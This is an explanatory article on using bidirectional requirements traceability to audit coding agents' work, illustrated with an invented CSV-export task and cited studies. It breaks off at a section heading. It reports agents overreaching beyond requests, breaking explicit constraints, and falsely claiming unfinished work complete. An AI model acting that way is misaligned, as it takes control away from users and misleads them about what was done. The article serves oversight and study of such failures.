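# Bidirectional requirements traceability for auditing software tasks delegated to AI agents

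## Requirements traceability and the two failures it detects

Requirements traceability is the software-engineering practice of recording which parts of a system fulfil which requirements. A requirement is one thing somebody asked for, small enough that a reader can judge whether it was met without considering the others. An engineer can use the record to find where the system fulfils a given requirement, or why a given part of the system is there. When an AI coding agent does the work, the record serves as an audit, comparing what the agent did with what somebody told it to do.

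*An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) gives the usual definition of requirements traceability, "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards. That life runs from the people who wanted the requirement, through specification and development, to deployment and use, with rounds of refinement along the way. The paper draws on studies involving over 100 practitioners and separates tracing before a requirements specification exists (who wanted this, and why) from tracing after it (what became of it in design, code and tests). It reports that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from the stage before the specification. An audit of an agent's work mostly covers the stage after it. The auditor takes the instruction as given, and so will not discover that the person asked for the wrong thing.

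The joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary for software engineering also defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". By this definition, a function that traces to no requirement has no recorded reason to exist, even if it is well written.

### Reading a traceability matrix

Engineers often keep the record as a traceability matrix, a table with requirements along one side and pieces of work along the other. A mark in a cell is a trace link: it records that this piece of work serves that requirement. Suppose a shop asks for a way to download its orders, and the work comes back as changes to three files. (The example is invented.)

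| Requirement | Orders page | Export code | Receipt email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The orders page has a download button | x | | |
| 2. The download lists every order of the chosen month | | x | |
| 3. Each line gives the date of the order | | x | |
| 4. Only administrators can download | | | |

Row 4 is empty, so no recorded change restricts the download to administrators. The work may not have been done, or somebody may have done it and forgotten to record the link, or the site may already have had the restriction. The receipt email's column is also empty, so somebody altered the message customers get after a purchase and no requirement accounts for it. This too may be innocent, for instance if the download cannot work without the alteration. A reviewer has to investigate an empty row or column before concluding that anything is wrong. Marks need checking too, because a mark beside requirement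 2 doesn't show that the export code lists the right orders.

A forward trace goes from each requirement to the changes that implement it, and a backward trace goes from each change to the requirement that justifies it. A reviewer who only traces forward will notice the missing administrator check but overlook the receipt email, because no requirement leads there. Tracing only backward has the opposite result, because the email is a change with no requirement behind it, while the missing check left no change to trace. An agent that changes nothing passes every backward trace because it has nothing to justify, and an agent that rewrites the whole program may well pass the forward one. Information retrieval measures the same two kinds of error as precision and recall.

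Prohibitions reverse the usual meaning of an empty row. A prohibition such as "leave the receipt email alone" is met when no change touches the thing it protects, so an empty row is the desired result.

### What safety-critical practice demands

Organisations that build dangerous machines require tracing in both directions. NASA's *SWE-052*, the entry on bidirectional traceability in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to perform, record and maintain it. The required links depend on the class of the software. For Classes A, B and C, they connect higher-level requirements to software requirements, software requirements to design components, and design components to code. Other links connect the software requirements to system hazards, to the tests or other checks that verify them, and to recorded defects. For Classes D and F, NASA does not require the links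 to design and code.

NASA's guidance covers both failures. A design element that the code does not fulfil is missing functionality. Source code with no parent design element is extra functionality, which NASA objects to because unnecessary features add complexity and more places for faults. It calls elements without a source "orphans" and asks the project team and assurance staff to discuss whether each one is necessary, rather than ordering its deletion. If the orphan is necessary, they add the missing requirement. Some orphans are unavoidable. When an architect splits a system into components, for example, the components need interfaces that no customer mentioned, and NASA lets the team trace those to the design decision that created them. Because this work takes labour, the handbook advises assigning the matrix to a named person.

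Civil aviation has its own version in DO-178C, the guidance that makers of avionics software use to show regulators that their code is fit to fly. The current version was published in 2011 (RTCA, *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one route to certification but doesn't require it. Applicants who choose it must follow it in all applicable respects (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The requirements are stricter for software whose malfunction could do more harm to the aircraft, with levels running from A, the most dangerous, to E, which has no objectives (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate ’78*, 2018).

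Avionics engineers want their software to have no unintended function, meaning nothing beyond what the requirements specify. One way they look for violations is to check the trace. If a low-level requirement does not trace to a higher-level one, someone may have added new behaviour, and the requirement goes to a safety assessment. *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability*, a guide from the consultancy AFuzion, explains that without links all the way to the code, a team cannot isolate the extraneous parts.

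The other way is structural coverage analysis. Engineers write tests from the requirements alone, run them, and measure which code never executed. If the tests cover every requirement and the code implements nothing else, all of the code should run. Code that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement, a feature that the team deliberately switched off for flight, or code that should not be there. This procedure predates the current version, DO-178C, which Holloway and Graydon describe as an update rather than a rewrite of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B.

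Writers often call the unwanted remainder "dead code", but they define the term differently. Some mean code that no requirement explains. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* uses it for code that no input can ever execute, and adds that nothing in DO-178C justifies leaving such code alone. NASA's *8.19*, a handbook topic on dead and dormant code, also counts code that runs but whose result goes unused. The difference matters for a backward trace because an unrequested feature usually runs, so a tool that looks for unreachable code will miss it.

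### What changes when an agent does the work

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a task that someone has described. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of the code. A commit is a set of changes that a developer or an agent saves to the project's history, usually with a short message. An issue is an entry in the project's tracker that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request proposes adding commits to the main version of the project, so that others can review them first.

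In such work, the two failures are underreach, a stated requirement that the agent's work does not fulfil, and overreach, a change or action that no requirement asks for or makes necessary. Supporting changes, such as the import line that a requested function needs to run, are not overreach, because the requirement makes them necessary.

NASA's engineers start from a numbered specification, whereas an agent's user typically starts from a sentence or two. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that developers rarely give a complete specification at the outset. They refine the request turn by turn and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. The requirements are then scattered through a conversation, and some later ones cancel earlier ones.

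Agents, meanwhile, produce a lot of output. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions that contained more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. A tool call is a single operation in which an agent reads, edits or executes something. Only 44% of the code that the agents wrote ended up in final commits.

It is also harder to find out why an agent made a change. On an avionics project, the engineer who adds a low-level requirement records its parent, and at the higher levels of criticality someone other than the author reviews it. An agent leaves a transcript, but its account of the work may be incomplete or false. Coverage analysis is also not enough on its own for checking an agent's work. It depends on tests derived from the requirements, and an agent that adds an unrequested feature can also add a test for it. Because that test runs the feature's code,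 coverage analysis can't distinguish the feature from those that were requested.

### Evidence from 20,574 sessions

The largest body of evidence on how often this happens in real use is the study by Tang and colleagues, who collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (stores of a project's code and history). Of these sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and cover September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from developers who had opted into public logging between January and April 2026. The sessions include both agents inside code editors and agents that developers run from a command line.

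The researchers counted breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4, a language model, read each full session and extracted candidate episodes with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 candidates. Two human experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and put the share of genuine ones at 93%. Finally, the model labelled every episode by form, cause, outcome and resolution. An episode could have more than one form.

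"Self-initiated overreach" accounts for 10.20% of the episodes (about 1,640), which is a share of episodes, not of sessions. Tang and colleagues describe two recurring patterns. In one, the agent treats a question as permission to edit. For example, a developer asked why one slide of a presentation was showing in landscape, and the agent changed the proportions of the whole document, although the developer wanted landscape throughout. In the other, the agent treats a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or architectural changes that nobody requested.

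The study attributes 66.99% of these overreach episodes to scope, meaning that the agent knew what the developer wanted and chose to do more. I would not rely on this number in an audit, because the cause nearly restates the symptom and the two human annotators agreed on causes only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for forms.

The 10.20% figure probably understates how often agents do more than developers asked. Some overreach is counted under "developer constraint violation", the most common form at 38.33%. In one such case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent built a full migration workflow. Other overreach was not counted because the study requires visible pushback. Of the 13,778 candidates rejected in the second pass, 14.97% (roughly 2,060) had been flagged for an unrequested action to which the developer had not objected.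 That is more than the number of overreach episodes the study kept. Some of those actions were surely welcome or necessary, and the extracting model tended to fault agents by its own standards. But a developer who never noticed an extra change could not have objected to it, and backward tracing is meant to find such changes.

Overreach's share of the episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, as did the overall rate of breakdowns per user message. The shares of constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports rose. Relying on pushback again makes the trend hard to interpret, because complaints can fall when agents improve or when developers check less.

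The study has no category for underreach. The closest is "inaccurate self-reporting" (22.58% of episodes), in which the agent typically presents partial or unverified work as complete. When one developer asked for an item-by-item check that a task was finished, the agent answered that all ten items were in place, but the developer's next message reported an error from a missing database column. In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, or about 1,000, the agent also violated an explicit constraint, for example by reporting a condition as satisfied when the required artifact was visibly missing. Some of these episodes may not involve unfinished work.

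In 35.68% of the discarded records, the extracting model had flagged a task as never carried out, and the second pass rejected the flag because file edits and tool calls can happen outside the chat log. Another 12.96% concerned sessions that ended before the agent could finish. So nearly half of the discarded records were suspected cases of undone work that nobody could confirm or rule out from the conversation alone. A reviewer would have needed the diff and a list of the developer's requests to settle them.

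## Dividing the instruction and the agent's work into parts that can be linked

Developers usually write an instruction as prose, and the agent returns changed lines. A reviewer has to divide both into parts before drawing trace links. If the parts are large, the reviewer can overlook a missing piece of a requirement that looks finished, or an unrequested feature in a change that looks justified.

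### Turning a request into a list

Suppose somebody tells a coding agent: "Add a button to the report page that exports the report as CSV. Use the page's date format and stop at 10,000 rows, with a message if the report is longer. Include a test. Don't change the PDF export." (The request is invented. CSV is a plain-text format for tables that spreadsheet programs can open.) It contains five requirements and a prohibition:

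- R1. The report page has a button that exports the report as CSV.
- R2. Dates in the file follow the page's date format.
- R3. The file contains at most 10,000 rows.
- R4. If the report is longer than that, the user sees a message.
- R5. The export has a test.
- N1. The PDF export stays unchanged.

R2, R3 and R4 all come from one sentence. Parts of a sentence need separate entries if one can be right while another is wrong. If R3 and R4 were combined as "the row limit", code that cuts the file off at 10,000 rows would seem to fulfil the entry even if the user never sees a message.

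In the prohibition, "the PDF export" could mean the PDF files that people download or the code that produces them. An agent that renames a variable in that code without changing the files violates the prohibition only under the second reading. The safer reading includes the code, because a reviewer can check it from the diff in seconds, and a developer who only cared about the files can waive the finding.

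*Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal rule for dividing requirements. Its benchmark, ReqMemBench, tests whether a coding agent can take over a client's project partway through. The paper divides what the client wants into "requirement atoms", which are complete requirements that the client could change, postpone or withdraw independently of the others, and that somebody could verify independently. Particular settings of the same mechanism are attributes of an atom rather than separate atoms.

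By this rule the figure of 10,000 is an attribute of R3, so a client who lowers it to 5,000 modifies R3 and does not create a new requirement. The date format is harder to place, but for an audit I would keep it as a separate requirement, R2, because an export with the wrong dates is a likely mistake and the reviewer needs somewhere to record it. In one of the benchmark's examples, the format of a date field is an attribute of the field, which suggests folding R2 into R1. That works for a benchmark that follows requirements through long conversations.

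Wang and colleagues treat bad divisions as errors. When they compare a model's list of requirements with their reference list, they don't count an entry as a match if it merges several atoms or covers only a fragment of one. They acknowledge that drawing these boundaries takes judgement.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks based on paid freelance software jobs, divided into 512 "requirement units", with three to seven per task. Each unit has its own question, to check whether the agent understood the requirement, and its own acceptance tests, to check whether the software fulfils it. No unit passes its tests before the agent starts work. For each task, the researchers also prepared a version of the software with one requirement deliberately wrong, and confirmed that the tests for that requirement rejected it.

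A reviewer can do something similar on paper by naming, for each entry, a check that could fail while the others pass. For R4, the check would be to export a report of 10,001 rows and look for the message.

The number of entries also changes how bad a result looks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the same software from GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, passed an average of 88.5% of the requirement units in a task but passed all of the tests in only 67% of tasks.

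### Requirements that the instruction leaves out

Clients leave a lot unsaid. Li and colleagues' 512 units include requirements inferred from the wider conversation between client and freelancer. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest models they tested, passed 37.5% of the units when it worked from the opening request and the supplied files without asking the client anything, and 93.2% when it had the complete requirements. The researchers needed jobs with incomplete opening requests, so the gap is probably wider than in everyday work, but a reviewer who lists requirements from the opening message alone could still miss much of what the client wanted.

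An implied requirement should be listed with its source so that somebody else can check whether the reviewer made it up. R2 requires the page's date format without specifying it, so the entry should give the format and name the file where the reviewer found it. ReqMemBench identifies the source message and any supporting messages for every change to a requirement.

Li and colleagues exclude proposals by the freelancer that the client never confirmed, and the same rule applies to an agent's proposals. If the agent offers to add a setting for the delimiter, the character that separates the columns in the CSV file, and the user doesn't reply, the setting has not become a requirement.

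*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a reviewer should infer. In its benchmark, FeatureLoop, an agent develops software through successive requests. The 61 tasks contain 147 groups of requirements that arrive after the opening request. Earlier requests supported the general direction of 42 of these groups, but they also constrained the exact behaviour enough to make early work low-risk for only 16. Another 85 depended on information that the earlier conversation didn't contain.

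The researchers constructed these sequences from public feature requests, so the proportions may differ for ordinary users. But an agent that builds what the user will probably want next is usually guessing at the details, and a reviewer who accepts such guesses as implied requirements will find very little overreach.

### When the user changes the request

Users also change their minds, so a reviewer who only adds to the list of requirements will end up with contradictions. Wang and colleagues record each change as an event attached to the message that caused it. An event can introduce, modify, postpone, resume or remove a requirement. All other requirements stay in force.

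In one of their projects, the client accepted a calendar dropdown for entering dates and later asked for the day/month/year format. Two messages later, the client also asked for "regular Enter input", apparently so people could type the date. The updated requirement allows both ways of entering a date and keeps the format. Someone who read only the last message would miss the format requirement.

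Changing a requirement also clears the record of whether the code meets it. If the user lowers the row limit in R3 to 5,000, the old test result no longer counts and the reviewer has to check again. Removed requirements stay on the list, marked as removed. Otherwise, code written for them would look in the backward trace like something the agent added on its own initiative.

It also matters whether the user is asking for something new or complaining about something unfinished. Feng and colleagues call these "evolution feedback" and "completion feedback". In their example, the user of a drawing program adds a new requirement by asking for connectors that reroute when somebody drags a shape. If the user then reports that a connector stayed in its old position, the requirement hasn't changed, and the agent hasn't met it. Listing the complaint as another requirement would count the same requirement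 twice and make the agent's first attempt look complete.

Keeping such a list by hand is tedious. Half of the requests in ReqMemBench come after 118 or more messages, of which only a median of six concern the requirements at issue. Language models also do the job badly, at least by a strict standard. Wang and colleagues gave six combinations of model and agent software the conversation so far and the new request, and asked for the updated requirements. For the 312 requests that were clear enough to act on, none of the six ever produced a fully correct list, meaning one that got every applicable detail of every affected requirement right.

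Some of the errors would damage an audit. In a circuit-board project, the client asked to move the battery connector to the back of the board. Claude Opus 5.5 had correctly noted the eight mounting holes when it reconstructed the existing requirements, but its updated list omitted the entire mechanical layout, which nobody had withdrawn. If a model keeps the list, a reviewer should compare each version with the previous one and check that a message explains each missing entry.

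### Choosing the change unit

Suppose the agent answers the CSV request with eight blocks of changes:

- H1. A function that produces the CSV file and stops at 10,000 rows.
- H2. The button.
- H3. A helper function that formats dates.
- H4. A test of the export.
- H5. A line that registers the route, the web address that the button calls.
- H6. A renamed variable inside the PDF export.
- H7. A setting for the delimiter.
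- H8. New spacing and line breaks in an unrelated file.

Each block here is a hunk, a contiguous set of changed lines in a diff. A reviewer could also work with larger or smaller pieces.

Whole files are the quickest parts to link. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 131 patches (sets of changes) by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The median patch changed seven files and contained 21 hunks, so working by file takes about a third as many decisions as working by hunk. But if H7 is in the same file as H1, the whole file traces to R1 and the delimiter setting goes unnoticed. New files need particular care because one file may contain several features, as Jiang and colleagues note.

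Functions are closer to the way people describe software, but much of a change can lie outside any function, for example in settings, page templates or documentation. A requested function can also contain a few unrequested lines.

A hunk ends where the unchanged lines begin, which may not be where one purpose ends and another starts. Two hunks may also depend on each other. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up its default storage system in a list. One hunk replaces the list's only entry, "local", with "sqlite", and the other changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". If only one is applied, the program looks for an entry that doesn't exist and fails to load, so a reviewer can't sensibly accept one hunk and reject the other.

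When Jiang and colleagues split the 131 patches into a separate commit for each hunk, the code could run after every commit in only 62.6% of the resulting histories. Splitting by file raised this to 72.5%. Here, "run" means only that the testing tool could find and load the project's tests.

Dividing the work into single lines doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people label each of the 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits, and required at least three to agree on a label. The labellers failed to reach that agreement on 14.3% of lines in production code (the product's own code, excluding tests and documentation), mostly because they could not settle whether a change was part of the bug fix or unrelated to it, which is much the same judgement that a backward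 trace requires.

The remaining option is to divide the work by behaviour, meaning something that the program now does differently. Requirements mostly describe behaviour, so this suits a forward trace. Jiang and colleagues approximate it by finding the commit at which each newly passing test starts to pass for good. Splitting by hunk produced an average of 29.7 commits per patch, against 8.6 for their own method, which groups changes by purpose. The finer split did not separate the behaviours, because the commit with the most newly passing tests accounted for 61% of all such tests under the hunk method, against 55% under theirs.

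A reviewer who looks only at behaviour will miss H6 and H8, because neither changes what the program does, and may also miss H7 if no test uses the setting. Hunks are a better starting point for the backward trace, as long as the reviewer splits any hunk with two purposes and joins hunks that only work together.

### Actions that leave no trace in the diff

An agent with command-line access can do many things the diff doesn't show, such as deleting files outside the project, installing programs on the developer's machine or altering database records. The diff also doesn't show anything the agent did and then undid.

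Some of these actions are easy to miss because the diff shows similar ones. If the agent deletes a file that the project's version control tracks, the diff lists every lost line and the developer can restore them, but the diff doesn't record the deletion of a file that version control ignores, such as a local settings file containing passwords. The diff also shows when the agent adds a package to the project's list of dependencies, but not when it only installs the package. In that case, the code will run on that machine but may fail on everyone else's.

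A push sends commits from the developer's machine to a shared server without changing the code. Even if every line of code traces to a requirement, the push may not, because the user may have wanted to look at the work before colleagues could see it.

Auditing such actions requires treating each command as a change unit. "Installed package X" or "pushed to the shared server" gets a column in the matrix like any other change, and can count as supporting if the requested work can't run without it. The reviewer has to get these entries from a log of executed commands, or by comparing the state of the machine before and after the work, for instance its installed packages and the files outside the project. The chat alone is not enough, as Tang and colleagues found when they tried to confirm suspected failures.

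Benchmarks reveal little about how often agents do such things. Before comparing versions of a project, Jiang and colleagues remove a fixed set of files that appear when the code runs, such as caches and test-coverage reports. Li and colleagues replace the clients' accounts and servers with local substitutes. Both choices make sense for studying code, but they prevent the results from showing an agent interfering with a client's real systems.

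### Tangled changes

The changes that do reach the diff are often tangled, meaning that a single commit serves several purposes. *Untangling Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2011) describes a developer who fixes a bug in one module, corrects a typo in another, updates an outdated call in a third, and commits all three changes together. Anyone who later links that commit to the bug report will also wrongly link the typo correction and the updated call to the report.

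In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller reported that up to 15% of the bug fixes in five open-source Java projects were tangled, and that on average at least 16.6% of source files were incorrectly associated with bug reports. A later, extended version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, puts the share of tangled fixes at 7% to 20%.

These percentages are less certain than they appear. According to Herbold and colleagues, Herzig and Zeller examined 3,047 bug-fixing commits by hand and could not classify 2,498 of them. Of the rest, 298 were tangled and 251 were not. The confirmed tangled commits are therefore 10% of the total, but 54% of those that could be classified. For this reason, Herbold and colleagues describe the 15% as a minimum, although the original abstract presents it as a maximum ("up to"). More recent papers, including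 *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025), report that 11% to 40% of commits are tangled.

A tangled commit does not necessarily overreach. Herbold and colleagues estimate that only 17% to 32% of all changes in bug-fixing commits fix the bug, compared with 66% to 87% of the changes to production code. Most of the difference comes from tests and documentation, which a careful developer would be expected to update along with the fix. An auditor who flagged everything except the fix would therefore mostly flag good work.

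Researchers have tried to separate tangled commits automatically. A common approach groups changes by structural dependencies in the code, such as one function calling another. *Atomizer* (2026) argues that structurally dependent changes may have different purposes, so it groups changes by the developer's apparent intent instead. The 2025 model uses one language-model agent to look for explicit dependencies, such as data passing from one place to another, and a second to look for conceptual ones. A third agent reconciles their results.

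Jiang and colleagues' tool, RucTangle, also requires the project to run after each commit. An agent groups the changes by purpose and proposes an order. If the project fails to load at some point, the tool tries another order, then requests up to two revisions from the agent, and finally merges neighbouring commits until the failure disappears. It produced a runnable history for all 131 patches, with a median of eight commits and an average time of 276 seconds per patch.

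Untangling makes a review easier. In a controlled study by Tao and Kim, cited by Jiang and colleagues, participants answered questions about a tangled change more accurately when they saw it as separate groups. But RucTangle works from the patch and the project's code, without the user's instruction. It would probably give H7 its own commit, with a message about adding a delimiter setting. The message would describe the change accurately, but the reviewer would still have to ask whether anybody wanted the setting.

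### Supporting changes

Nobody asked for H5 either, but R1 can't work without it because the button needs a registered route to call. This makes H5 a supporting change. The category is necessary because no instruction mentions every import and helper, but it is also the one most likely to be used to excuse an agent's unrequested work.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, use a narrow rule. They removed the contents of selected functions from existing projects, told agents which functions to restore, and compared the results with the original human code. A language model then labelled the differences. It applied the label EXTRA_EDITS when an agent also changed other functions or files and the requested functions did not "mechanically require" those changes. The rule gives three kinds of mechanically required change:

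- an import that the requested function uses
- a helper function that it calls
- a type definition that it refers to

A change is also exempt if the human version contains an equivalent one. Most audits have no human version to compare with.

Under this rule, H3 is a supporting change as long as the export function calls it, though it also fulfils R2 directly. H5 doesn't fit any of the three kinds, because the export function never calls the route. Instead, the web framework uses the route to find the function. A reviewer therefore needs a wider rule and should ask whether the requested feature would work without the change.

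The rule also accepts some changes the feature doesn't need. If the agent puts the delimiter setting in a small helper and H1 calls it, H7 counts as mechanically required, even though the agent could simply have written a comma. The function call only proves that the agent's version uses the setting. Removing the change and rerunning the tests is a better way to check whether the feature needs it.

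Patel and colleagues' label for unfinished work, INCOMPLETE, is narrower than underreach. It applies if the agent leaves a requested function empty, makes it raise a "not implemented" error, or makes it return a value beside a to-do comment. An agent that forgets R4 leaves no placeholder, so a search for placeholders would not find the omission.

A count of these labels would not measure overreach well either. Each comparison gets one main label, and the judge must prefer INCOMPLETE and five kinds of behavioural difference to EXTRA_EDITS. If an agent handles errors differently from the human and also edits an unrelated file, the main label records only the error handling, though the extra edit can appear as a secondary label. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's labels by hand, but mainly to see whether it recognised changes to input checks and error handling, so the accuracy of EXTRA_EDITS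 is uncertain.

### The matrix for the CSV export

Once both lists are ready, the reviewer can fill in the matrix. An "x" means a direct trace link, an "s" means a supporting change, and a "!" means a change that breaks a prohibition.

| | H1 export function | H2 button | H3 date helper | H4 test | H5 route | H6 PDF rename | H7 delimiter | H8 reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 CSV button | x | x | | | s | | | |
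| R2 date format | | | x | | | | | |
| R3 row limit | x | | | | | | | |
| R4 message | | | | | | | | |
| R5 test | | | | x | | | | |
| N1 PDF unchanged | | | | | | ! | | |

The row for R4 is empty, so the agent has not delivered the message. The omission is worse because R3 works, so someone who exports a 12,000-row report gets a file that looks complete but lacks the last 2,000 rows.

H1 has two marks, which is normal because one function can serve several requirements. R1 needs three blocks. If the user withdrew the row limit, the reviewer would have to split H1 instead of rejecting all of it.

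Three of the eight blocks lack a justification. H7 and H8 have empty columns, and the mark for H6 records a violation rather than a reason for the change. The three are not equally serious. The reformatting mostly wastes the reviewer's time, while the team will have to maintain the delimiter setting. The rename may be the smallest of the three, but it goes against an explicit instruction.

If the agent had put everything into one commit and the reviewer had used the commit as the change unit, the matrix would have a single column. It would still show that R4 is missing and that something touched the PDF export. But it would hide the delimiter setting and the reformatting, because the commit containing them would trace to R1, R2, R3 and R5.

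## From each requirement to a change: finding what was left undone

In the forward trace, the reviewer fills in the matrix row by row. For each requirement, the reviewer looks for changes that could fulfil it, decides whether they do, and records the evidence.

### Tracing one requirement

For R3, the limit of 10,000 rows, the reviewer first works out where the code would have to enforce it, which is somewhere between fetching the report's rows and writing the file. A search of the diff for "10000" or "limit" leads to H1. The reviewer then runs a check that could fail, exporting a report of 10,001 rows and counting the rows in the file. The entry in the record might read "H1; a report of 10,001 rows gave a file of 10,000" rather than "H1 looks right", so that somebody else can repeat the check.

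The reviewer does the same search for R4 and finds nothing. H1 stops at the limit and returns the shortened file, and neither the button nor the page contains a new message. Confirming that the message is missing takes longer than finding one, because it could be anywhere, including in code the agent didn't touch. The entry should therefore list where the reviewer searched and record that exporting 10,001 rows showed no message.

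*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar instruction to a language model that grades agents' work on real users' requests. The model has to "map every core requirement to its implementation location or identify its absence". If a reviewer records only the locations, nobody can tell later whether an empty row means the work is missing or the reviewer never looked. The agent's closing summary may suggest where to search, but its claim that something is finished is not evidence.

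### Attempted, partly fulfilled and fulfilled

A mark in the matrix doesn't show how completely a requirement was met. A requirement is attempted if a change was meant to address it, partly fulfilled if some of what it specifies works, and fulfilled if all of it does. If the agent had added the export button but forgotten the route in H5, R1 would only be attempted, because clicking the button would produce an error. If the report had two date columns and the agent had formatted only one, R2 would be partly fulfilled. In both cases, the matrix could show the same "x" as it does now.

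*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with an automatic check that passes if the agent modified a specified set of files. By itself, that check shows only that the agent attempted the task. The benchmark also runs tests where it can, and language models write a review of each session. In a sample report on one model's 32 sessions, 11 reviews rated the end result fit for purpose. The most common weakness was partial completion, with seven reviews finding required documentation or schema work incomplete.

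With the verdicts added, the forward trace of the CSV export looks like this:

| Requirement | Changes found | Result of the check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 CSV button | H1, H2, H5 | Clicking the button downloads a CSV file | Fulfilled |
| R2 date format | H3 | Dates in the file match those on the page | Fulfilled |
| R3 row limit | H1 | A report of 10,001 rows gives 10,000 | Fulfilled |
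| R4 message | None | The same export shows no message | Not attempted |
| R5 test | H4 | The test runs the export and passes | Fulfilled |
| N1 PDF unchanged | H6 | The diff renames a variable in the PDF code | Broken |

### Empty rows, scattered changes and prohibitions

If the site already showed a warning whenever it shortened a download, R4 would need no change, and its row would be empty even though the user sees the message. The reviewer should then link R4 to the existing code and mark it as already met, so that the agent gets no credit for it. If a requirement concerns behaviour that existed before the agent started, the reviewer can run the same check on the old and new versions. A requirement that passes on both was already met, and the agent broke any requirement that passes only on the old version.

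R1 has the opposite difficulty, because the export function, the button and the route may sit in three different files, and each can look finished when the feature doesn't work. Shi and colleagues describe a commerce application in which MiniMax-M3, a language model, added new server functions after receiving feedback. The pages still sent inconsistent requests to inconsistent routes, so users could not complete the workflow. In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built the server side of a workflow-management tool and the code to call it, but left a placeholder where the interface should have been. A reviewer who checked the pieces separately could have passed much of either application. When a requirement is spread over several files, the reviewer should start by using the feature as a user would, which for R1 means clicking the button and opening the exported file.

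For a prohibition such as N1, the reviewer lists the files that produce the PDF export and looks for them in the diff, which leads to H6. Software can do this part reliably. For example, Podivilov and colleagues have a check that fails if the agent modified any file outside an allowed set.

An unchanged file doesn't always show that a requirement was met. If the agent had edited an existing date function that both exports use, the PDFs might have come out differently even with the PDF code unchanged. If the user cares about the PDFs themselves, the reviewer should also export one from each version of the code and compare them. To check prohibitions on actions, such as "don't push", the reviewer needs the command log.

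Prohibitions also deserve a separate count, because an agent that does nothing keeps all of them.

### Grading without a test for every requirement

Few instructions come with a test for each requirement, and writing those tests could take longer than the task itself. The alternative is to read the change and check it against each requirement. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do this in two stages.

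In the first stage, an agent explores the project as it was before the change and writes a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that any correct solution should satisfy. Each criterion gets a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). In the second, another model reads the task, the diff and the criteria, without their weights, and marks each criterion as satisfied or not. It can't open the rest of the project or run anything. The score is the weighted share of satisfied criteria:

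score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the patch satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reviewer of the CSV export gave a weight of 3 to R1, R3 and N1, 2 to R2 and R4, and 1 to R5. The weights add up to 14. The agent earns 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9, so it scores 9/14, or about 0.64. The grader has to score a partly fulfilled requirement as either 0 or 1.

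Gerek and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects, using 7,291 patches from 15 systems whose test results were already known. On the 400 tasks where some patches had passed the tests and others had failed, a randomly chosen passing patch scored higher than a randomly chosen failing patch for the same task 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 83.8% on tasks that the researchers had not used to tune the rubric-writing prompt.

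Scores also seem to distinguish between failed patches, which a pass or fail result treats alike. When Gerek and colleagues ranked the 15 systems by the scores of their failed patches alone, the order almost matched the ranking by tests passed (a rank correlation of 0.968, where 1 means identical order).

The score is much less reliable as an absolute measure of completeness. The projects' own accepted solutions averaged 0.814, and only 59 of the 500 satisfied every criterion. Some solutions may have been imperfect, but the rubrics may also have included criteria the task didn't require, and the graders made mistakes. An agent that scores 0.8 may therefore have done everything the task required.

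Individual cases show errors by both the rubrics and the tests:

- In one Django task, nine patches fixed a crash on an out-of-range year and scored 1.0. All of them failed the tests, which expected the text "0-0-0", although the bug report never mentions it.
- A patch to Astropy scored 0.943 despite a malformed line that stopped the code from loading.
- Four patches to another Django task made the same effective one-line change and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

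Changing the rubric affected the scores more than repeating the grading did. When the model graded the same patch repeatedly against one rubric, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.02. With newly generated rubrics for the same task, the standard deviation was about 0.08, and a patch's score shifted by 0.11 on average. An auditor comparing several agents, or several attempts by the same one, should settle the list of requirements first and keep it fixed.

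The rubrics also give points for restraint, such as not weakening tests or changing unrelated code. A patch can meet these criteria without fixing anything, and as a group they barely distinguished passing patches from failing ones. Counting those points in a forward trace would hide missing work. The validation also covers mostly small jobs; the median accepted solution changed seven lines.

### Agreement with human graders

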